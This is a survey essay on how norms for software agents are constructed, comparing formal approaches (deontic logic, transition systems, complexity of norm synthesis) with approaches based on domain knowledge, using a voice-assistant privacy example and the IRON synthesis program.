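# Constructing norms for software agents: formal approaches and approaches based on domain knowledge

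## What a norm for a software agent is, and where its content comes from

In computer science, a norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids a software agent to do something, often only under certain conditions. A software agent is a program that works on tasks without a person directing each step. Viana, Lucena and Alencar (2021), in *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language*, add that such programs exchange messages and act on their own initiative. Several agents in a shared environment make up a multi-agent system. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, use the term "artefacts" for things in the environment that have no goals of their own, such as a database or a robot arm.

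*Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) treats a home voice assistant as one agent among many. A smart watch might send the assistant a voice recording, and might also send the wearer's heart rate to a health app. Different companies write these programs, and nobody can rewrite all of them to suit one household. If each program can instead look up norms that state what it may do with a user's data, it can adapt beforehand rather than being refused or asking the user another question. Researchers call such a system a normative multi-agent system.

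The same literature also uses "norm" to mean behaviour that is simply common. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019), in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*, distinguish this sense from rules of expected behaviour. A norm in the sense of common behaviour exists once enough agents choose the same action, even if none of them represents a rule, and an agent that seeks the highest payoff may follow the norm without recognising it as one. Anyone constructing a norm needs the prescriptive sense, because a designer can only check, dispute or amend a rule that somebody has written down. Researchers can still derive a prescriptive norm from common behaviour by observing what agents regularly do and writing it down as a rule.

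### The parts of a norm

Viana and colleagues list seven properties of a norm: the agents it addresses, the deontic concept (obligation, permission or prohibition), the state it regulates, the condition that activates it, the condition that ends it, the rewards for fulfilling it and the punishments for violating it. Many authors use fewer. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) uses conditional norms with a sanction and a deadline because they are common in the field and still easy enough to reason about.

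*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language in which a norm has the form φ → ψ, where φ is the activation condition and ψ is what follows from it. If ψ is an obligation, it is written obligation(*a*, *m*, *g*, *d*), meaning that agent *a* must bring about the state *g* before the deadline *d*, as long as *m* remains true. The obligation becomes active once φ holds. It ends as fulfilled if *g* comes about in time, as unfulfilled if the deadline passes first, and as inactive if *m* becomes false. The programmer can attach a separate sanction rule to any of these endings.

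Their example has two agents, alice and bob. When a certain value rises above 5, alice has three seconds to reach a given state. The value is 20, and alice misses the deadline. A sanction rule then checks that alice is not in an emergency and creates a fine of 20. The fine activates another norm, which gives bob two seconds to apply the fine multiplied by a factor, here 10, so alice owes 200. If bob does nothing, a further sanction calls for bob's removal from the system. This toy example shows, as a bare list of parts would not, that some other agent has to carry out a sanction and may need a norm of its own.

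At the opposite extreme, Serramia and colleagues define a norm as either Prh(*x*), which prohibits the user's device from doing *x*, or Per(*x*), which permits it. They note that the field has no standard definition of a norm, and they choose the simplest one because a richer definition would require domain knowledge, meaning facts about the particular application area. Any condition must then be part of *x* itself, as in their example "share if the user is notified".

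Even with simple norms, a system needs a default for actions that no norm mentions. *Regulated MAS* (multi-agent systems), by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, describes two possible defaults. A system can prohibit whatever no norm permits, or permit whatever no norm prohibits. The same rules give opposite results under the two defaults for every action they don't mention, and there will be many such actions on a device that installs new apps every month.

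### The weather app

The short position paper *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2023) describes a user who asks a voice assistant about the weather. Before answering, the weather app asks for access to the user's contacts so that it can send those contacts a message recommending the app. The user is tired or in a hurry and says yes, against their real preference, to get the forecast. A study of cookie banners by Kretschmer and others, which the paper cites, suggests that people do answer like this. It found that users ignored the banners 70% of the time and clicked on them for privacy reasons only 10% of the time.

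The authors do not write out the norm that would govern the request. With the parts described above, it could read:

> If a weather app asks for the user's contacts in order to advertise itself, the app must not read them until the user grants access in the settings menu. If it reads them anyway, the assistant must cut off the app's access to all personal data within one minute.

Some of this is logic and some of it is knowledge about voice assistants and the people who use them.

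| Part | Logical form | Facts about the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | any agent *a* in role *r* | "weather app" is a role, and outside developers fill it |
| Deontic mode | forbidden | this user objects to the data flow |
| Action | *a* does *x* | an address book is a type of data that apps can read |
| Condition | if *c* holds | some apps want contacts for advertising, and a forecast does not need them |
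| Expiry | until *e* holds | a yes in the middle of a request is poor evidence of consent, a choice in the settings is better |
| Sanction | if *a* does *x* anyway, agent *b* must do *s* before time *t* | the assistant is able to cut off access, and a minute is soon enough to matter |

The left-hand column is a usable piece of logic even without the right-hand column. A logician can work out when two rules of this form contradict each other without knowing anything about smart speakers. But the left-hand column fits a rule that forbids the app to read the contacts just as well as one that forbids it to read the user's postcode, which it needs for the forecast.

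The deontic mode is where a small formal decision changes the outcome most, although it looks like pure logic. When a user strongly favours a data flow, Serramia and colleagues hold in the position paper that the assistant should be obliged to carry it out. In the prediction paper of the same year, Serramia and colleagues turn the same preference into a permission. If the data is an address book, the assistant must hand it over under an obligation but may decline under a permission.

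### Preventing violations or responding to them

After settling a norm's wording, a designer must still choose how it takes effect. Regimentation makes violations impossible. Enforcement, which some authors call regulation, leaves the agent able to violate the norm but gives it reasons not to, such as a fine, a lost reward or a bad reputation. Noriega and colleagues credit Jones and Sergot with the distinction in this technical setting, and illustrate it with a bank. The bank's software can keep an account from going into overdraft, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, so the bank needs a rule and a penalty for such cheques.

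The weather app illustrates both cases. As long as the app can reach the address book only through the assistant, the assistant can refuse to release it, and the sanction in the norm above is unnecessary. But if the user lets the app have the contacts to send relatives a storm warning, the assistant can't stop the developer from later using the list for advertising, so enforcement is the only option left.

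Many researchers distrust regimentation. Morris-Martin and colleagues report the view of Bench-Capon and Modgil that a system whose agents always comply should not count as operating through norms at all, and Noriega and colleagues remark that a constraint nobody can violate looks more like a law of physics. This disagreement is partly about what the word "norm" means. These researchers want to protect the agents' autonomy, but a user who wants their contacts left alone has little reason to care about an advertiser's autonomy. *Governing Governance* (2017) makes the more practical objection that an agent ought to break a norm in some exceptional circumstances, as when a driver has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. Similarly, a health app may need to break a norm against reaching the wearer's contacts if the wearer collapses. If the norm omits such an exception, agents in a regimented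 system cannot work around the mistake, so regimentation makes errors in a norm's content more harmful.

Enforcement also takes effort, mostly to find out what agents have done. An agent with an obligation has an interest in showing that it has fulfilled it, but a violated prohibition is detected only if someone is watching. Noriega and colleagues note that detecting such violations requires monitoring throughout the system. In Yan and colleagues' classification, the monitor can be a central authority, a group of agents that police the others, or each agent policing itself. Adding monitors may not always help, since Morris-Martin and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Balke and others that beyond some point the burden of enforcement outweighs its benefits.

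### What the position paper claims

According to Serramia and colleagues in the position paper, researchers have studied norms thoroughly, but most proposals take a formal perspective. Some research does construct norms to capture a user's privacy preferences, but those methods need domain knowledge, which is hard to obtain and keep up to date for AI technologies.

The claim is a criticism of methods for privacy norms, not of experts and handwritten rules in general. The paper discusses two such methods, a user survey by Abdi and others and a model by Zhan and others that predicts norms from the survey's data. Both build on contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the expectations of its context. For example, a person may share a photo with friends but not with the public, and the recipient is then the context that determines whether sharing is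 acceptable. The paper uses "domain knowledge" to mean contextual information of this sort. It also criticizes the survey because norms that reflect common opinion make sensible defaults but cannot fit each individual.

The paper supports its statement that most proposals are formal with examples but no count. The works it cites, on norm systems that are free of conflicts, avoid over-regulation, or stay small, fit that description. It argues that domain knowledge is hard to obtain because the contexts that matter in a social network differ from those that matter for a voice assistant. A method that needs a list of contexts therefore needs a new one for each technology, and the paper considers it too strong to assume that the list will be available. That is reasonable, but it establishes only that the work does not carry over from one product to the next, not how much work there is. The paper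 offers even less evidence on maintenance. It remarks that preferences change over time and new situations arise, but it reports no attempt to keep a set of norms up to date. The claim should therefore be read as a diagnosis by people who know the field, and the costs still need to be measured.

Developers of expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s, faced a similar problem. They questioned human specialists and encoded their answers as if-then rules. A famous example is MYCIN, an early system that diagnosed blood infections. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, name the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" as the main obstacle to wider use of such systems. Anyone writing a norm that depends on facts about roles, data types and accepted practice also needs a source for those facts. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) identifies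 a related problem, that people must translate norms into logic by hand, and proposes using language models to address it.

The position paper proposes predicting a user's missing preferences from those of similar users, a technique called collaborative filtering, and states that this works without domain knowledge. But the method needs a list of actions about which users have preferences, and whoever draws it up must decide whether to treat "share contacts with the weather app" as one item or to separate sharing for advertising from sharing for storm warnings. A user may well approve of one and object to the other, and a merged item cannot record that. So the approach probably needs some domain knowledge, though much less than a survey of contexts does.

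### Two questions about one norm

Formal approaches and approaches based on domain knowledge answer different questions, and answering one does not settle the other. Researchers use formal methods to work out what form a norm takes, what follows from it, and whether a whole set of norms has some desirable property. They use domain knowledge to work out what the norm should require.

Designers of such systems have long made this distinction. Noriega and colleagues divide the vocabulary of a regulated system into a part that serves every application, with concepts such as action, event and obligation, and a part specific to one application. In an online marketplace, the specific part would include the types of product, the rules for changing a price, and the fact that a bank transfer is a kind of payment. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) applies the same division to norms of accountability.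 A duty to keep appropriate logs belongs to any accountability relationship, while an organisation's best practice and its choice of sanctions depend on the application.

One system can therefore use both approaches, and a good one probably has to. Suppose a survey shows that users object to advertising through their contacts, so a developer adds the norm from the weather example. Suppose also that the assistant already has a norm that obliges it to complete any request the user has confirmed aloud. When the hurried user says yes, the old norm obliges the assistant to give the app the contacts, and the new one forbids the app to read them. A formal check can find this conflict before the product ships, but a survey probably would not. The check cannot determine which norm should take priority. To decide that, the developer needs domain knowledge, in this case that a spoken yes in the middle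 of a weather query is weak evidence of what the user wants.

The same division explains how each kind of work can meet its own standards and still fail. Formal work can produce a set of norms that is consistent, small and easy to verify but wrong about every user it governs, while work based on domain knowledge can produce a list of well-researched preferences that are each correct but impossible to follow together.

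### Who constructs the norms, and when

The literature also classifies construction methods in two other ways, neither of which matches the split between form and content. The first is by who constructs the norms. In a top-down approach, a central authority with a view of the whole system makes the norms and puts them into force. In a bottom-up approach, norms emerge among the agents, each working from its own experience, so researchers need a threshold for deciding when a norm has emerged. Kampik and colleagues report that most studies use 90% of the population, some require all of it, and others accept a simple majority, at the risk that the population swings back and forth.

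The remaining distinction is when the norms are constructed. Off-line construction fixes them at one point, usually before the system runs, using the information available then. The standard reference is Shoham and Tennenholtz's 1995 work on social laws for artificial agents. On-line construction continues while the agents are running. A manufacturer that ships every assistant with a ban on advertising through contacts works top-down and off-line. If it watches for complaints and issues new rules by update, it works top-down and on-line. An assistant that learns only from its own user's answers works bottom-up, and it has to keep asking the same kind of questions that led the user to agree carelessly.

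Off-line norms suit a system that is static and well understood. Morris-Martin and colleagues observe that when circumstances change, the designers have to rework all the agents, and some institutions cannot stop running while that happens. Kampik and colleagues make the same point about the Web, where no designer can anticipate every situation and the mix of agents changes over time. The objection applies fully to voice assistants, since their makers do not control which apps will exist next year.

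Serramia and colleagues place their proposal between the established top-down and bottom-up approaches. It would give each user a separate set of norms, as bottom-up work does, but build those norms from knowledge of all users, as top-down work does. It would also keep revising the norms on-line for as long as the device is in use.

Existing on-line methods can discover norms of coordination from events alone, but a norm about preferences needs evidence of what the user would have wanted. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that watches simulated cars at a junction, tries out rules such as "give way to the right", and lets the successful ones spread. The program starts with no knowledge of the situations the cars will meet, but it can test whether a rule succeeds because collisions are observable. In the weather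 app's case, the user said yes, the forecast arrived, the message went out to the contacts, and nothing in the log shows that anything went wrong.

Revising norms on-line also creates a problem that off-line norms avoid. Kampik and colleagues point out that the norms may change while an agent is partway through a compliant plan, so that the remaining steps violate them. If the prohibition on sharing contacts arrives after the weather app has read half the address book, the assistant can withhold the other half but cannot take back the names the app already has.

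## What proofs establish about norms

Proving anything about a norm requires a language with exact rules of inference, usually a deontic logic (a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition). The best-known one, standard deontic logic, adds a single operator, O, to propositional logic. O*p* means that *p* ought to be the case. The same operator is enough to define the other two concepts, since *p* is forbidden if there is an obligation to avoid it (O¬*p*) and permitted if there is no such obligation (¬O¬*p*).

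The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains the obligation operator O through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some worlds are acceptable relative to ours, and O*p* is true if *p* holds in all of them. *p* is permissible if it holds in at least one acceptable world and forbidden if it holds in none. The logic assumes there is always at least one acceptable world, which gives axiom D, that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. If a voice assistant ought to release a user's contacts and also ought not to, then it both releases and withholds them in every acceptable world, which is impossible.

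These definitions leave open which worlds are acceptable. Logicians acknowledge this when they distinguish a norm from a normative proposition. An official who tells a driver "you may park here for one hour" can create a permission by saying so, while a passer-by who uses the same words only reports one. A common but disputed view is that only the report can be true or false. On that view, the logic applies to reports of norms that somebody has already issued.

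In *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, Odelstad and Boman (2018) write that they are interested only in the logical form of their norms, not their "material content". Their example is a team of robots collecting nuclear waste on a grid, each with a protected square of nine cells around it. If two robots' squares do not overlap, neither robot may make a move that causes the squares to overlap by two or three cells, though an overlap of one is allowed. Because only the logical form interests them, Odelstad and Boman do not ask whether an overlap of two cells is too close for a robot carrying nuclear waste.

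Their formal tools do show a designer which choices exist. They use a theory by Kanger and Lindahl that classifies norms by whether an agent may bring about a state of affairs *q*, whether it may prevent *q*, and whether it may do neither. That makes eight combinations, and the logic rules out the one in which none of the three is permitted. Suppose *q* is "the weather app has the contacts" and the agent is the assistant. The simple norm Per(*x*) from the prediction paper by Serramia and colleagues fits four of the remaining seven combinations, one of which is an obligation to hand the contacts over. A designer who writes only "permitted" therefore leaves open which of the four applies.

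### Chisholm's paradox

Standard deontic logic fails on norms that apply when another norm has been violated. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised the problem in 1963, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* illustrates it with the example of a promise to help a friend on Friday. Let *k* stand for keeping the promise and *a* for apologising on Saturday.

1. You ought to keep your promise: O*k*.
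2. It ought to be that if you keep your promise, you do not apologise: O(*k* → ¬*a*).
3. If you do not keep your promise, you ought to apologise: ¬*k* → O*a*.
4. You do not keep your promise: ¬*k*.

These sentences seem consistent, and people are often in this situation. But O*k* and O(*k* → ¬*a*) imply O¬*a*, because whatever follows from what ought to be the case also ought to be the case, and ¬*k* and ¬*k* → O*a* imply O*a*. So you ought to apologise and ought not to, which contradicts axiom D.

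Any norm with a sanction has the same structure. Suppose the weather app must not read the contacts. If it does not read them, the assistant must not cut off its access. If it does read them, the assistant must cut off its access. Once the app reads the contacts, which is the case the designer wrote the sanction for, standard deontic logic implies that the assistant both must and must not cut off its access.

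The obvious repairs do not work well. Dropping axiom D leaves the two opposed obligations in place, and in logics of this family a single such pair implies that everything is both obligatory and forbidden. Giving both conditionals the same form makes one of the four sentences redundant, although in English all four are independent. If the sentence about not apologising becomes *k* → O¬*a*, it follows from ¬*k* alone, and if the sentence about apologising becomes O(¬*k* → *a*), it follows from O*k* alone.

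Carmo and Jones proposed in 2002 to separate ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally you ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but actually you ought to apologise. These obligations no longer conflict because they are expressed with different operators. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that the proposal does not make clear which obligation should guide action. It suggests that the two obligations differ only in when they apply. You ought not to apologise while you can still keep the promise, and you ought to apologise once it is settled that you will not keep it.

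The computer scientists Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum call Chisholm's paradox the most severe of the paradoxes and extend standard deontic logic with several operators to handle it. They wanted to specify information systems with "soft" constraints, which describe the ideal but which users can violate. The programming language of Yan and colleagues, described above, avoids the contradiction by applying a sanction rule only after an obligation has ended. In this case logic did change how people write norms. A norm written with an activation condition, a deadline and a separate sanction can represent what should happen after a violation.

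### Laws that remove actions

Much formal work on software agents does without deontic operators. Shoham and Tennenholtz define a social law as a ban on certain agents taking certain actions in certain states. A law that banned nearly every action would prevent nearly all harm, so they also require the law to be useful. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) summarises this condition. The designer picks certain states as focal, and an agent in one focal state must always be able to reach another, whatever the other agents do.

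Bench-Capon's *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* describes a standard example from a 2007 paper by van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge. Two trains run in opposite directions around a circular line. Their tracks are separate except in one narrow tunnel, where the trains crash if both are inside. Each train is away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it or inside it, so the pair has nine possible states. The law has to prevent the state in which both trains are in the tunnel. The law in the paper forbids either train to stop in the tunnel, and it forbids the eastbound train to enter unless it is waiting and the westbound train is away.

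This law gives priority to the westbound train. Giving priority to the eastbound train would prevent crashes just as well, because the model distinguishes the trains only by direction. If one train carried commuters and the other gravel, a railway would care which went first, but the proof that the law works gives no reason to prefer either version.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful social law is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution to such a problem quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The naive method is to try every law. If a designer could forbid any combination of 20 actions, there would be about a million laws to try, and with 100 actions there would be about 10³⁰.

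### Checking a norm against a model

The diagram of the trains is a transition system, a model that lists the states a system can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) gives a general definition of norms on such a model. In each state, the norms prohibit a set of joint actions, where a joint action consists of what all agents do at the same moment. At least one joint action must remain allowed in every state.

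The designer states the goal in a temporal logic, which can express what happens along the possible paths through the model. In the logic CTL, AG *p* means that *p* holds in every state on every path. EF *p* means that some path leads to a state where *p* holds, and AF *p* means that every path eventually reaches one. A program called a model checker then tests whether the formula holds in the model without the forbidden actions.

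Checking a norm in this way requires that someone has already proposed it. The norm synthesis problem is to decide whether, given a model M and a goal formula φ, there is a set of norms under which M satisfies φ. This is also NP-complete if the norms depend only on the current state. Dell'Anna and colleagues report van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge's result that the problem is NP-complete for goals in ATL, a temporal logic about what groups of agents can bring about, but solvable in polynomial time if the goal is a propositional formula without temporal operators.

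Norms that depend only on the current state cannot achieve some goals. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a producer can serve one customer per round, two customers keep coming back, and every request should eventually succeed. A norm against serving one of the customers starves that customer, but with no norm at all, the producer might serve the same customer forever. A norm with memory solves this by requiring the producer to serve the customers in turn.

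Allowing norms to have a memory makes synthesis harder. The problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, so computing time must grow exponentially in the worst case, and a solution may need exponentially many internal states. Huang and colleagues also study an agent that joins later and has to work out which norms are in force. A computer can quickly determine whether the newcomer will recognise the norms whatever it does. Determining whether the newcomer could recognise them by choosing its actions cleverly is harder (PSPACE-complete).

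All of these results measure difficulty against the size of the model, which grows quickly as components are added. Two trains with three states each have nine joint states, while ten household devices with three states each have 59,049.

### The weather app in four states

The weather app from the previous section fits into a model small enough to check by hand.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
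| Query: the user has asked for the weather | the app asks for the contacts | Request |
| Request: the app is waiting for a reply | the assistant hands over the contacts | Shared |
| Request | the assistant refuses, and the app gives the forecast anyway | Answered |
| Shared: the contacts have left the assistant | the app gives the forecast | Answered |
| Answered: the user has the forecast | the user asks again later | Query |

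Let *c* be true in Shared and *w* in Answered. Without a norm, the system can move from Query through Request to Shared, so AG ¬*c* ("the contacts never leave") is false. If a norm forbids the assistant to hand over the contacts, the only remaining path runs from Query to Request to Answered and back to Query. This norm does what its designer wanted. Shared is now unreachable, so AG ¬*c* is true, and AG EF *w* is also true, which means the user can still get the forecast from every reachable state.

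Synthesis is easy here too. The model has five transitions, so a norm could remove any of 32 sets of them, but the norms must leave every state at least one exit. Query, Shared and Answered have only one exit each, so only three options remain: remove nothing, forbid the handover, or forbid the refusal. Of these, only forbidding the handover keeps the contacts from leaving.

But this conclusion depends on the goal, which came from outside the model. Another user may want the app to have the contacts so that relatives get storm warnings through it, and a third may not care.

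| User | Goal besides getting the forecast | What the norm forbids |
|---|---|---|
| objects to sharing | AG ¬*c*: the contacts never leave | handing over the contacts |
| wants relatives warned | AG AF *c*: the contacts always leave sooner or later | refusing to hand them over |
| does not mind | none | nothing |

The states, the actions and the method are the same in all three rows, and each norm provably achieves its goal. The model doesn't indicate which row describes the assistant's owner. A designer could add a proposition "this user objects" and split each state in two, but somebody would still have to find out whether it is true. Researchers have also formalized contextual integrity in temporal logic, but the accepted practices of each context still have to come from outside the logic.

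The model also includes an easily missed assumption about the domain, that the app gives the forecast after a refusal. If the app instead withheld the forecast and sent the user back to Query, forbidding the handover would protect the contacts but make the forecast unreachable, and no norm could achieve both goals. Somebody has to test the app to learn which model is right.

### Freedom from conflict, minimality and compactness

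Researchers want a set of norms to have certain general properties besides achieving the goal. One is freedom from conflict, which means that the agents never reach a situation in which they cannot comply with all the norms that apply. In a transition system, a conflict is a state from which the norms together remove every action. In the example described earlier, one norm obliges the assistant to complete any request confirmed aloud, and another protects the contacts. The first forbids the refusal and the second forbids the handover, so the assistant has no permitted action in the state Request.

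Other conflicts are harder to define. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) describes freedom from conflict as the main property that researchers verify, and argues that logically consistent rules can still conflict. Suppose one rule forbids drivers to cross a red light, and another forbids it but allows them to make up for it by paying a fine. The rules are logically compatible, but only under the second has a driver who pays the fine put things right. A checker can flag such a pair only if somebody has already decided that it counts as a conflict.

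The same paper mentions a check for gaps, such as a speed limit that accidentally fails to cover motorcycles. This helps whoever drafts the rules, but somebody has to know about motorcycles, include them in the checker's input, and decide whether leaving them out of the rule was an accident.

A set of norms is minimal if removing any restriction would defeat the goal. For the user who does not mind sharing, all three options in the weather model let the forecast through, but only the empty set of norms is minimal. Minimality protects the agents' freedom of action. Whether a restriction is necessary depends on the goal, so a norm that is essential for one user can be unnecessary for another.

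A compact set of norms has few norms, each covering many cases, so there is less to write down and process. Bench-Capon shows that a rule with exceptions is much shorter than a list of what each train may do in each of nine states: a train must move, unless it is eastbound and waiting, in which case it must stand still unless the westbound train is away. He notes that lawyers commonly write rules in this form.

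Compactness and minimality can conflict. Suppose an assistant has three norms, each of which stops it from sharing the user's contacts with a particular weather app that wanted them for advertising. Replacing these with one norm about all weather apps makes the set more compact, but it also blocks a fourth app that would have sent storm warnings. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reviews methods for constructing norms, describes how a program called IRON handles this conflict. IRON observes a running system, generalises norms only after enough evidence, and makes a general norm more specific again if it performs poorly.

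As of 2013, according to Alechina and colleagues, the available checking tools had been tried only in small case studies. They expected the theoretical complexity of these problems to be a poor guide to practice, because in other fields problems with a bad worst case often turn out to be manageable. They recommended building usable tools, applying them to real cases and then revising the theory.

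### Finding a norm from labelled behaviour

The methods above need a complete model of what the agents can do. Dell'Anna and colleagues instead start from recorded traces, which are finite sequences of states that the system went through. Each trace has a label indicating whether the behaviour met the system's objective. The task is to find a norm that the agents violated on every bad trace and on none of the good ones.

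The motivating example is traffic. A designer wants to avoid collisions, but "do not collide" is not much use as a norm because drivers do not directly control whether they collide. If collisions in the data always happen at very high speed, the designer can forbid speeding instead.

These norms have a condition, a deadline, and a state that is forbidden or obligatory in between. An agent violates a prohibition if the condition holds at some point, the forbidden state occurs then or later, and the deadline does not fall between them. Norms of this form cannot capture every difference in behaviour. For example, none can separate a good trace *s₁*, *s₂*, *s₃* from a bad trace *s₁*, *s₁*, *s₂*, *s₃*. If *s₁* is the state in which an app asks for the contacts, the method cannot find a rule that allows one request but not two in a row, unless the state descriptions include a count of requests.

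Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that the task is NP-complete even for a single prohibition. Their proof translates 3SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, into this task. 3SAT is the problem of deciding, given a list of clauses such as "*x* or not *y* or *z*", whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes all the clauses true.

- Two special states, *s* and *t*, appear in traces constructed so that *s* must be the norm's condition and *t* the forbidden state. Going from *s* to *t* is then a violation unless a deadline state lies between them.
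- Each variable gets two states, one for "true" and one for "false". A good trace runs from *s* to *t* through both of them, so at least one must be a deadline state.
- A bad trace goes from *s* to *t* twice, once through each of the variable's two states. At least one of the two trips must be a violation, so the two states cannot both be deadlines. Exactly one of them is, and this fixes whether the variable is true or false.
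- For each clause, a good trace runs from *s* to *t* through the three states that would make the clause true. At least one of them must be a deadline state, so at least one part of the clause is true.

A suitable norm therefore exists exactly when the clauses have a solution, so a fast general method for finding norms would also solve 3SAT quickly. The same complexity holds for obligations and for sets of norms up to a given size. It also holds for revising an existing norm as little as possible, where the size of a revision might be the number of alternatives added to or removed from the norm's conditions. Small revisions matter when people already accept a norm that does not quite work, but computing the smallest one is in general as hard as finding a norm from scratch.

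A norm that classifies the recorded traces correctly may still be a bad norm. If every recorded collision happened in the rain and no successful trip did, a ban on using windscreen wipers would classify all the traces correctly. Rejecting the ban requires knowing that wipers help drivers see in the rain.

The labels are the bigger difficulty for the weather app, because its log does not show whether the user minds. If one user minds and another does not, the same trace needs both labels, but Dell'Anna and colleagues define the problem so that each trace is either good or bad. The app could record the user's identity in every state, but then each user would have to label their own traces.

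Alcaraz, whose review includes this complexity result, has an architecture that trains an agent under the supervision of a component that reasons about explicit norms. He remarks that users often have to write these norms by hand, and that finding the reasons for exceptions may be even harder. He therefore develops an algorithm to extract such reasons from data.

### Comparison with law

Bench-Capon examines these models from the standpoint of legal reasoning and finds that they suit software better than human law. Removing transitions amounts to regimentation, which an online institution can achieve by greying out a menu option, but a legislature rarely can. Removing transitions is still a reasonable way to study a law, as long as the reader treats the result as describing what happens if everybody complies.

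To model sanctions, a designer has to add the punishment's states and actions to the diagram. Bench-Capon distinguishes penalties by their effect on the people involved. A library fine may work like a fee, where the reader is happy to keep the book and the library to take the money. A parking fine may compensate the authority even though motorists resent it. No payment would be enough after a train crash, so the penalty has to deter. The diagram looks much the same in all three cases. How a given fine works depends on what people value, and only some motorists consider a parking fine a price worth paying.

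Deterrence also depends on the chance of detection. If an app developer earns $2 from misusing an address book and is caught one time in ten, the fine must exceed $20 for misuse to lose money on average. Both figures have to come from outside the logic. Huang and colleagues suggest attaching costs to forbidden actions instead of removing those actions, but leave this to future work.

Bench-Capon also observes that people can follow a norm only if they can tell whether they are complying. In the train model, everything outside the tunnel's approach is a single state, "away". On a long line, the driver of the eastbound train may be unable to see whether the westbound train is away, and may wait a long time to find out. A law can therefore look fair and workable in a coarse model but not in a detailed one.

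People follow some norms even without a penalty. Drivers don't much mind which side of the road they use as long as everyone uses the same one, so once the rule exists, it is in their interest to follow it. Some people also obey the law simply because it is the law. Bench-Capon represents this by labelling transitions with the values they promote, such as safety, progress or compliance, and letting each agent rank the values. The modeller again has to find out what the ranking is.

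### Proofs about changing norms

A proof about a fixed model no longer applies when the model changes. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) addresses this by extending ATL to express such changes, with operators that grant an action to agents, or revoke it, in all states that meet a condition. The paper adapts its opening example from Grosinger's 2025 work on proactive learning, in which robots reason about which actions they need to acquire. Two robots look after Bob, an elderly man. If the medicine drawer is stuck, the second robot should gain the ability to open it. If Bob gets a new medicine that heat would spoil, the robots should lose the ability to take it somewhere warm.

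A second example shows what the logic can prove. Two robots carry an oxygen tank around a circular home with a salon, a warm balcony and Bob's room. The tank moves only if both robots go in the same direction. The first robot can go left or right, but the second can only go left, and going left from the salon takes them across the balcony, where the tank should not be. If the second robot gains the ability to go right, they can reach Bob in one step. If the first robot then loses the ability to go left until they reach Bob, the tank provably cannot get warm on the way. With only the second change, the first robot could go only right and the second only left, so the tank would stay in the salon and never reach Bob.

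Older work on social laws fits into this framework. Galimullin and colleagues show how to translate a law that removes actions in particular states into a revocation in their logic, so that the law achieves its goal exactly when the translated formula is true. Checking the effect of a given change takes polynomial time, but deciding whether some change within a fixed size limit would achieve a goal is NP-complete.

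The formal model also covers what agents know. Suppose one robot can sense only temperature and the other only the strength of the Wi-Fi signal in Bob's room. Allowing the second robot to go right is then not enough to guarantee that they reach Bob in one step, because the robots don't know for certain where they are and can't settle on a direction. The update must also give them information about their location. Similarly, an update to an assistant's norms may fail if the apps that must comply can't tell when the new norm applies.

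The size limit in this work is meant to keep changes to the system small, but it does not limit the effort people spend discovering that a change is necessary. In Bob's case, somebody has to learn that the new medicine is sensitive to heat before the update can begin.

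## Simulations of automatic norm construction

The synthesis methods described so far need either a complete model of the system or labelled recordings of its behaviour. Other researchers have built programs that need neither. These programs monitor the agents as they run and create a norm when something goes wrong. In *Online Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues say they automate this work because designing norms by hand takes time and leads to errors.

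One such program is IRON (Intelligent Robust On-line Norm synthesis), mentioned above for how it generalises norms. *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems* (Morales, 2015) describes it in detail and reports tests on a simulated road junction and a simulated online community. IRON starts with no norms and no knowledge of how the agents will behave, and the agents do not help write the norms.

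### How IRON writes a norm

Morales explains the method with two roads that cross on a three-by-three grid. Car *a* is driving east and car *b* north, and both enter the middle cell on their next move. Sensors give IRON a description of every cell. A test supplied by the designer then flags the collision as a conflict, which is any situation the designer wants to avoid.

IRON next goes back one step and picks a car to blame, say *a*. Just before the crash, *a* had nothing to its left, nothing in front and a car on its right that was heading left, and its action was "go". The new norm forbids that action to any car in the same position:

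⟨{left(nil), front(nil), right(car-heading-left)}, prh(go)⟩

This is a narrow version of the rule that drivers give way to the right. If IRON had assigned the fault to *b*, it would have produced a rule to give way to the left. Either rule works, so IRON could choose between the cars at random. Morales notes that a random choice fails for a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre, where only the overtaking driver is at fault and identifying that driver takes some knowledge of traffic. IRON tries to identify the driver at fault by comparing each collision with similar ones from its records.

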